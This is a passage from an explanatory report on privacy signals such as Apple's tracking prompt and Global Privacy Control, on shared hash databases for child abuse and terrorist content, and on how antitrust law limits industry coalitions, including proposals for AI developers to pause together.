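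Many users refused. Early estimates of the share who agreed ranged from under a quarter to nearly half, depending partly on whether the count included people who never saw the message. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cut its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta was campaigning against the policy, but its estimate gives some idea of what Do Not Track had been asking advertisers to give up.

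The policy has been less effective against tracking that doesn't use the identifier. Researchers at Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about the same number of tracking libraries, which are ready-made code that sends data to outside companies. They also found a few apps that used an identifier computed on a company's servers to recognise the same phone. Apple could switch off its own identifier completely, but it had to find and punish each use of a substitute separately.

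Apple both sets the tracking rules for apps and competes under them, which has brought it trouble with competition authorities. Its definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies, so Apple can use data from its own services for advertising without showing the same message. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy, but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. Other companies' apps often needed a second consent message to satisfy European privacy law, and the authority thought this burden fell hardest on small publishers. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million on similar grounds that December.

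### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google faced a harder choice because its browser and its advertising business were in conflict. In January 2020 it said that within two years Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, which advertising networks use to follow people between sites. A set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox would replace them. With one of these tools, Chrome itself would work out a user's broad interests, such as fitness or travel, and give advertisers those instead of a browsing history.

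Rival advertising companies objected that they would lose their data while Google kept its data on people signed in to its services. The UK's competition regulator took the complaint seriously, and in 2022 Google made legally binding promises that gave the regulator a say before Google removed the cookies. Google postponed the removal three times. In July 2024 it decided to keep the cookies and let users choose, and in April 2025 it dropped the plan for a new message offering that choice. That October it retired most of the Sandbox tools, citing low adoption, and the regulator released Google from its promises.

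Advertisers had little reason to adopt the replacement tools while the old cookies still worked, and Google couldn't easily withdraw the cookies while under the regulator's scrutiny. Apple, with no comparable advertising business to protect, had imposed its change on everyone at once and dealt with the competition authorities afterwards. Chrome still allows third-party cookies unless users turn them off.

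### The same signal with a law behind it

A group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. It works almost exactly like Do Not Track, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. But California's privacy law gives residents a right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's regulations require covered businesses to treat such a signal as a valid use of that right.

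The law also settled the argument over what the signal means by requiring sites to stop what the statute calls selling or sharing data. This is narrower than what the Do Not Track campaigners wanted, since a company can still collect data about visitors to its own site. Brave and DuckDuckGo send the signal by default, much as Microsoft did with Do Not Track in 2012. But people install those browsers largely for privacy, and the Do Not Track specification had allowed that choosing a privacy browser could count as stating a preference.

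California's attorney general brought the first case in August 2022 against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million. The state alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them and had ignored their opt-out signals. The health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025 after the attorney general found that it kept sharing data about people who had opted out. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the farm and garden chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. These sums are small for such companies. Tractor Supply's fine was less than 0.01 percent of its annual sales of nearly $15 billion.

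Compliance is much better than it ever was with Do Not Track, but still patchy. Starting in December 2023, researchers at Wesleyan University repeatedly visited about 11,700 sites from Californian internet addresses. Among the sites that appeared to come under the law and kept a readable record of each visitor's choice, fewer than half recorded an opt-out when they received the signal. In 2025, Consumer Reports reported that 12 of the 40 online retailers it tested still seemed to target adverts at people who had sent it. Neither group could see what the companies did with data on their own servers, so both relied on outward signs.

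From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require every browser to include a setting for sending the opt-out signal. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in October 2025, Chrome and Safari users needed an extension or another browser to send it. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before that also covered mobile operating systems. The Act does not require browser makers to switch the setting on, so its effect will depend on how many people find it and turn it on. Do Not Track would have had the same limitation if websites had honoured it.

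## What do shared databases of harmful content lose when big platforms stay out?

When a large platform stays out of a shared database of terrorist videos or child abuse images, the other members miss whatever it would have added, its own users go unprotected, and people who post the material gain somewhere to go. The other members still have little reason to leave. Checking uploads against the list loses them very little, since most companies don't want such material and the list saves them work, whereas an advertiser that honoured Do Not Track lost money by doing so.

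### How platforms recognise a file

The lists contain hashes, which are strings of numbers that a program calculates from a file to identify it. Platforms exchange hashes because sharing the files themselves would spread the material and, for child abuse images, would usually be a crime.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar numbers for pictures that look alike. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* notes that perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce, store and use. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is the best-known perceptual system. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each part.

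Suppose a fingerprint has only four numbers, and those for a known image are 120, 80, 200 and 40. A resized copy gives 121, 79, 198 and 41, so the differences add up to 5. An unrelated photograph gives 60, 150, 90 and 170, and the differences add up to 370. If the platform sets a cut-off of, say, 20, it treats any total below that as a match. A higher cut-off catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

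Matching finds only material that someone has already identified. It misses new photographs of abuse and new images that offenders generate with AI, which are a growing problem.

### Child abuse images

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Companies send reports to its CyberTipline, and its analysts look at a file at least three times before adding the file's hash to NCMEC's list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 300 companies made reports that year, so many of them do not take NCMEC's list, although some may use other lists.

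The system depends on a few large contributors, with five companies making more than three-quarters of the reports. Most of what companies find is old material. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos they submitted in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have turned up 1.4 million times over 20 years. A large company that doesn't look for the images does more damage than one that uses the list without reporting anything, which does the others little harm.

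The 2023 figures below come from NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). The 2025 figures for Meta, TikTok and Amazon come from a US senator's inquiry, as reported by The Record, and those for Google and Apple come from Heat Initiative (2026), a group that campaigns against Apple's policy.

| Company | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (all services) | 30.7 million | nearly 11 million |
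| Google | 1.5 million | more than 1 million |
| TikTok | 590,000 | 3.6 million |
| Amazon (without Twitch) | 26,000 | more than 1.1 million |
| Apple | 267 | fewer than 300 |

In 2023 Meta made about 115,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material for every one that Apple made. Differences in how their users behave are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Google, Microsoft and Dropbox use systems like PhotoDNA, according to a lawsuit described by 9to5Mac, but Apple has not done the same for photos in iCloud, its online storage service.

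### Apple's abandoned plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a system called NeuralHash that would have checked photographs on the phone before they went to iCloud. The phone would have calculated a perceptual hash of each photograph and compared it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches, and an employee would then have checked them. To guard against a government adding other pictures to the list, Apple said it would use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

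Privacy groups objected that a phone that could search for abuse images could search for anything else a government demanded. Within two weeks, researchers produced pairs of different images with the same NeuralHash. Apple paused the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022, the same month it introduced an optional setting that stops Apple itself from reading a customer's iCloud photographs. In 2023 it said that scanning would create new ways for thieves to steal data and could lead to broader surveillance.

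Apple's refusal may not save it much money. Heat Initiative, which wants Apple to change course, estimates that the company earned about $150 million over five years from customers in three countries who store abuse images. Nobody outside Apple knows how many such customers there are, but even if the estimate is right, the sum is trivial for a company with yearly sales of over $400 billion. Apple's reputation for privacy is worth far more to it, and sincere concern about surveillance would lead to the same decision.

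Apple also belongs to the Tech Coalition, which companies founded in 2006 to work together against online child abuse, and it was a member when the group launched a new programme in 2020. No one could therefore have inferred the difference in the table from a list of members.

### Why the counts mislead

Report counts are a poor measure of how much abuse there is or how hard a company is trying, partly because of end-to-end encryption. It lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company can't hash pictures on its servers. Meta began making it the default for Facebook messages in December 2023. NCMEC heard of 29.2 million incidents in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before, and Facebook's figure fell the most, according to the NZ Herald. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the "likeliest factor".

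The number of reports fell by even more, because NCMEC had started to let companies bundle related incidents into one report. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, bundling and Meta's encryption both lowered the totals. So the fall in Meta's reports since 2023 doesn't show that there is less abuse on its services, and the part caused by bundling doesn't show that Meta is doing less about it.

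Encryption can't fully explain Apple's figure, though. Engadget points out that WhatsApp, whose messages are end-to-end encrypted, made nearly 1.4 million reports in 2023. WhatsApp can still check profile and group photographs, which it doesn't end-to-end encrypt, and act on messages that users report. Most of Apple's customers haven't switched on the stronger iCloud setting, so Apple could match their stored photographs.

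High report counts can also be misleading. The Record reports that Amazon's AI division made more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and that none could be acted on because they lacked a location or a suspect. The senator's figures also include an allegation that TikTok consistently reported incidents unrelated to child exploitation. A coalition that judged its members by the number of reports they made would reward both companies.

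### What the law requires

American companies must report child abuse material they become aware of, but no federal law requires them to look for it, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of how far the published figures can be trusted. A company that doesn't look has little to report. In an internal message quoted in iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM*, Apple executive Eric Friedman wrote that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say".

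Congress would have trouble ordering companies to search. The US constitution restricts searches by the government, and a court might treat a company that searches under orders as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. Voluntary searches avoid this problem, so the programme works partly because no law requires it.

Widening the duty to report is easier and has had a large effect. The REPORT Act of 2024 added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to what companies must report, and raised the fines for deliberately failing to report. NCMEC received 62,891 reports of trafficking in the first half of 2025, up from 5,976 a year earlier. The crime is unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year, so companies probably knew of far more cases than they reported.

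The courts have not filled the gap so far. In July 2026 a federal judge in California, Noël Wise, dismissed a lawsuit against Apple by two victims who said their images were circulating on iCloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Wise accepted Apple's defence under Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and said that only lawmakers could fix the problem. West Virginia has sued Apple separately under state consumer protection law. The state's Attorney General's Office argues that Apple can't claim to be a passive conduit because it controls its own hardware, software and cloud services.

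The European Union has the opposite difficulty, because its privacy rules for electronic communications forbid messaging services to scan without an exemption. The exemption lapsed in April 2026. In July the Council, which represents the member states, approved its return until 8 April 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*. Detection remains voluntary, and services that scanned during the lapse risked breaking the rules. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes a vote to leave out any communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) confirms that apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are excluded.

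### Sharing information about people

Offenders often meet a child on one service and then suggest moving to another. An image list doesn't help if there is no known image yet. The Tech Coalition started the Lantern programme in November 2023 to deal with this. A company that catches an offender can share a "signal", such as a username, email address, web link or phrase used in grooming, and the others can check whether the same person is active on their services.

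In the trial, the file-storage company MEGA supplied links to abuse material it had removed. Meta followed them up and took down more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. One fairly small member therefore made a big difference to a huge one, although that figure comes from the companies themselves. Each new member adds something, but the arrangement fails completely for a child whose abuser suggests moving to an app outside the programme. (AI companies have begun to exchange information about misuse in a similar way.)

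A signal about a person needs more care than a hash. Two people can have similar usernames, and a wrong signal could bring an innocent person under suspicion on several services at once.

### The terrorist content database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. When a member removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database, with a label explaining why. Other members can check new uploads against the database and send any matches to a human reviewer. Each member applies its own rules and doesn't have to remove content that matches.

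The table compares GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* with the one that GIFCT published for 2024.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and texts | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Services named as using the database, or preparing to | 24 | 23 |
| Hashes on which another member has commented | about 2 percent | about 2 percent |

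Membership grew by almost a fifth and members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, yet the number of distinct items in the database stayed level. The database averages about six hashes per item, because people re-edit the same material and one item can have more than one type of hash. The video of a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for almost 120,000 hashes, and the livestream of the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, for about 91,000.

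GIFCT welcomed seven members in 2025: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. None is on the list of services that use the database or are preparing to. The list may be incomplete, and an AI developer might have joined mainly for the research and the briefings on attacks. But when GIFCT says its members have more than five billion monthly users, it is counting users of every member, whether or not that member uses the database. The number of users whose uploads are checked against the database must be smaller, and GIFCT doesn't publish it.

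### TikTok, X and Telegram

Coalitions usually worry about firms that refuse to join, but WIRED reported in 2024 that GIFCT had refused TikTok membership, although TikTok had more than a billion users and terrorist groups were using it. At the time, the four founding companies controlled GIFCT's board, and three of them competed with TikTok for viewers. An excluded platform can't check uploads against the database or contribute what its own moderators find, so GIFCT's members also went without anything TikTok's moderators would have added.

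GIFCT has good reasons to be selective. Applicants must publicly ban terrorist content, handle complaints and appeals, regularly publish removal figures, commit to human rights and support civil society groups. These conditions keep out companies that only want the good name, a persistent problem for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. They also keep out the platforms that terrorists like best. GIFCT tries to reduce this problem by coaching applicants, and as a result three platforms published their first transparency reports in 2025.

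X, formerly Twitter, was in at least one sense a nominal member of GIFCT, since it kept its seat on the board while dismantling much of its own safety work. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent worldwide, and its trust and safety engineers by 80 percent. WIRED found that X's leadership role in GIFCT had become a problem for the organisation.

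By the time GIFCT published its 2024 report, its board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. X was still listed as a database user, but it left GIFCT altogether in 2025, "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", as GIFCT put it. The database didn't shrink, so any loss is that X's moderators no longer get the other members' hashes and that the database lacks the material they would have added. X still has to report child abuse images because US law requires it.

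At the start of 2026, TikTok was a member, and Discord and Twitch had become the first companies on the board that weren't founders. X and Telegram were not members. Telegram doesn't appear among the companies that joined in 2024 or 2025, or on either list of database users. It has cooperated more on child abuse images. In December 2024, four months after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, Telegram joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British counterpart of NCMEC, and agreed to use its hashes. Telegram had ignored requests to join the foundation for years, so the arrest probably mattered more than any persuasion by other companies.

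### Where extremists go

The most thorough work on leakage is the political scientist Tamar Mitts's 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate*, which compares where more than a hundred militant and hate organisations were active, and what they posted, with how strictly each platform moderated. Groups that lost accounts on strict platforms moved to more lenient ones. Many also kept a toned-down presence on the big platforms, where the potential recruits were, and saved harsher messages and organising for elsewhere. Some rallied supporters by presenting their removal as a grievance.

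On this account, differences between platforms create the safe havens, and those differences grow if GIFCT's members become stricter while the rest stay as they are. The evidence is observational and the groups chose their own platforms, so it can't show exactly how much of their movement between platforms was due to moderation. A group might also prefer Telegram for its large channels or encryption.

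Moving to another site can also shrink a community. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that left Reddit, a discussion site, for their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became much less active and attracted fewer newcomers. In one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining users showed more signs of hostility and fixation on an enemy. A smaller, angrier group may do more or less harm than a larger one, depending on what its angriest members do.

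When a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch, a GIFCT member, cut off his livestream within two minutes. Somebody had already saved a copy, and a version on Streamable, a small video site that didn't join GIFCT until 2024, had more than three million views before the site removed it. The Streamable copy mattered because people shared its address on much bigger platforms. Those platforms could have blocked the link, so members can reduce the damage when a non-member hosts a harmful video.

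A platform can stay outside the coalition without becoming a haven for terrorists. In November 2019 Telegram, working with the European police agency Europol, removed many accounts run by Islamic State supporters. Some of these supporters tried to regroup on TamTam, a Russian messaging app that wasn't a GIFCT member, and TamTam deleted their channels too. It didn't need a shared database, since channels that openly support Islamic State are easy to recognise. Non-membership is therefore a poor guide to what a platform will tolerate, and X's departure doesn't by itself prove that it will tolerate terrorists.

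### When a mistake spreads

Wider coverage also spreads mistakes. If one platform wrongly labels a news report or a recording of a war crime as terrorist propaganda and adds its hash to a shared database, people may lose access to it on 20 platforms instead of one. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in 2020 of "content cartels", in which a few large companies decide what may appear on everyone's platforms with little outside scrutiny.

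Meta, for example, mistakenly put a cartoon criticising the Colombian police into its own bank of banned images, and its systems then removed the cartoon wherever users posted it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98 percent of them had won. Even so, the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

Outsiders can't easily check GIFCT's database for similar mistakes, because a hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows. Sometimes even members can't, because privacy laws limit how long a company may keep a file it has removed. If a company deletes the original and leaves the hash in place, nobody can tell whether the hash belongs in the database. GIFCT gives the loss of the original as one reason members withdraw hashes.

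GIFCT replies that the database doesn't remove anything. Members review matches under their own policies, can record that they disagree with a hash, and withdraw hashes that no longer meet the criteria. In most of their feedback, members agree with the hashes they looked at. GIFCT also commissioned a review by START, a research consortium on terrorism, and GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out the recommendations on transparency and accuracy that year.

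But that feedback covers only 2 percent of the database, and the share didn't rise in 2025. Members also choose which hashes to comment on, so their agreement is weak evidence about the other 98 percent. Small companies with few moderators gain the most from a shared list, but they are also the least able to review each match by hand.

NCMEC has shown that an outside check is possible. It hired a contractor, Concentrix, to examine the files behind its list, and in 2024 it reported that 99.99 percent of them were correctly listed. NCMEC's list was easier to audit than GIFCT's would be, because NCMEC keeps the files and the law defines child abuse material fairly clearly. GIFCT's members have "slightly different operational definitions" of terrorism, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same video.

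## Can a coalition pressure non-members without breaking competition law?

GIFCT lets each member make its own removal decisions. This also has a legal benefit, because competitors who agree on how to treat an outsider, or on how much to sell, may break competition law.

In the United States the main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal "per se", whatever the competitors' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

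If five rival bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, they break the law, whatever their motive. If they agree on a common test for metal fragments in flour, a court would ask whether the test shuts out other bakers or raises prices, and would probably let it stand. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that a US statute guarantees this kind of review, called the rule of reason, to organisations that develop standards. The law is therefore more lenient towards common standards than towards agreements to hold back, which coalitions already find the most difficult to achieve.

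A safety motive doesn't justify a restraint on competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous designs. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant may argue that its rule helps competition but not that competition itself is dangerous. In the Court's view, even if the engineers were right about safety, they needed to persuade Congress.

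### Refusing to deal with a holdout

A firm acting alone may usually refuse to do business with whomever it chooses, but firms that refuse together risk breaking competition law. Apple acted alone in 2020 when it announced that Safari would reject long-lived website certificates, and Ford and General Motors each acted alone when they told suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates.

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that this joint refusal would be illegal if proven. The association could run a testing laboratory, but its members could not agree to refuse gas for burners that failed its tests.

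The Court was more lenient in a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops that had expelled a member. It held that the rule of reason applied unless the cooperative controlled something a shop needed to compete. Most coalitions can therefore expel members who break the rules. But Olson's remedy for free riding was a benefit reserved for members, and withholding that benefit becomes legally riskier the more a holdout needs it.

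### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large advertisers, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of content that advertisers might not want beside their adverts, such as hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Advertisers used the group to bargain with platforms for safety standards, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*. Many of these advertisers stopped advertising on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk took it over.

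X sued the federation and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, a month after announcing that it had rejoined GARM. It claimed that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. X considered their coordinated use of GARM's standards an illegal boycott (The Next Web, *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors*). On 8 August the federation said it would halt GARM's activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). X added more companies to the suit in February 2025.

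Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case on 26 March 2026. A private plaintiff in an antitrust case has to show "antitrust injury", meaning harm from a loss of competition and not merely a loss of business. Boyle found that X had not shown this, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). She noted that X had not alleged that the boycott would help a rival platform "corner the supply market for online advertising space", as quoted in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026). JURIST reported that the same court dismissed a similar suit by the video site Rumble but left Rumble free to try again.

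The advertisers had won, but the federation settled with X in July 2026 and promised not to revive GARM or start anything like it, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*. A firm that dislikes a coalition's standards can therefore end the coalition with a lawsuit it doesn't win, if the coalition has less money for lawyers.

The ruling also offers other coalitions less protection than the result suggests. Boyle held that X had not suffered the kind of harm an antitrust claim requires, partly because the advertisers were its customers and had no social network of their own to promote. She did not hold that advertisers may boycott a platform together. A coalition of AI developers that jointly cut off a rival would stand to gain its customers, so it could not rely on the same argument.

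The FTC, which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, used a merger case to challenge the same practice. Omnicom wanted to buy The Interpublic Group of Companies (IPG) for $13.5 billion. They were the third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space in the United States, and the FTC said that together they would be the largest in the world. It alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain sites, partly through industry associations.

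The FTC's final order of September 2025 bars Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views unless an individual client expressly tells it to (FTC, 2025). Each advertiser can still avoid any site it likes, but the agency can't make that choice for all of them. PYMNTS reported that the FTC later settled with other agencies over alleged boycotts, in a case that eight states joined.

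Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that the order's main purpose is to frighten agencies and deter even independent refusals to deal, which are legal. No court tested the FTC's allegations, and Omnicom had a merger to complete, so the order is weak evidence of what section 1 prohibits, though it does show how much a regulator can get from a firm that needs its approval.

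### Agreeing to pause

AI developers already cooperate in ways that raise few legal problems. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, have an arrangement to share information. Antitrust law becomes a serious obstacle when developers want to slow down together.

The most detailed plan for that is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. An evaluator tests each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

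| Version | What makes a developer pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | Considerable, because a court may see a limit on output that is illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that every developer uses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real |
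| Pausing requirement | A law | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The mutual auditor may not avoid the competition law problem, even though no developer signs anything with a rival. Each developer would promise to pause when the auditor reported that another developer's model had failed, so one firm's failure would still cut another firm's output. Courts have also inferred an agreement between competitors when each signed a matching deal with the same intermediary, knowing the others would do the same. Felstead thinks developers would have a better case if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion.

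A single promise can include both a step a company can take alone and a step that requires an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, which might create an agreement to restrict output.

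*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) argues that the features that would make a pause work would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers would need firm commitments, a duty to report failures, checks on one another and consequences for anyone who defected, and each of these would help show that they had agreed and what they had agreed to. In the economic models of earlier sections, a promise of restraint holds only if the other firms can detect and punish cheating. Lawyers would approve a pause in which each firm decides alone, but those models predict that it would fail.

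A pause might still survive in court. Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or in an industry such as sports, where rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist. Under the rule of reason, the developers would then have to overcome National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, in which the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead suggests that AI may be different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. That may make a judge more charitable, but unsafe buildings can also kill people who are not customers.

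A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of a lawsuit. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Felstead therefore expects antitrust law to deter some cooperation that a court would have allowed, and GARM's closure is good evidence for this.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs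 argue this was a deal to improve products more slowly than competition would have required, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies about the pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with a private agreement.

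The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Courts do not treat rivals as conspirators merely because they act alike, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. An essay and approving social media posts are weak evidence unless the plaintiffs also find private contacts between the companies. They would also have to show that the companies did slow down. But they have an advantage that X lacked, because the Sherman Act protects customers who get less for their money.

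A public proposal can still be illegal. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs can't use, the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if no one accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal terms for ending a price war with its only competitor.

### Waivers and guidance

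In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials need not take part in them. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't have to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the debate over a waiver understates what existing law allows.

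Altman and Miller are probably right about testing and sharing information, but a joint slowdown is legally riskier. A promise by federal agencies not to sue over a slowdown would give only partial protection, because it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Full protection would have to come from Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had sought a narrow exemption for AI companies through the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

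The request drew criticism in Washington. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

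The companies' critics outside government have similar suspicions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that it proposed to slow. A slowdown that binds everyone equally tends to preserve the front-runner's lead, and Amodei's essay itself says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's concern about safety may be entirely sincere, but an exemption would also protect coalitions whose members were insincere.

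The US Department of Justice and the FTC could instead explain how they would apply the existing law. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours (categories of conduct they would not challenge) for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

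In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts, mostly former senior officials of the two agencies, whether rivals that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report on the panel's anonymous answers, says that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it intends to challenge a plan. One member said that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social goals would soon be used as excuses too.

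One member preferred binding rules to any agreement, arguing that the major developers had already shown they did not act on incentives to protect the public. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety within existing law. The Chamber doesn't give the number of replies, so "most" could mean a handful of people, but few groups have a better understanding of how the agencies think. Guidance would also be easier to correct than a statute if it turned out badly.

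Felstead wants guidelines on when the rule of reason would apply to a pause, and does not favour a general exemption for AI companies either. But neither guidelines nor an agency's waiver would bind a judge hearing a private lawsuit.

Even a full antitrust exemption would not bind a holdout. It would allow willing developers to agree to slow down, but a firm that refused could carry on as before, and might gain more once its rivals had slowed. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would bind the holdout and remove the antitrust problem. Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and sets out steps that Anthropic is taking alone. Neither the legislation nor Anthropic's steps require an agreement between competitors.

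## Which AI companies have signed safety pledges, and do signatories behave differently?

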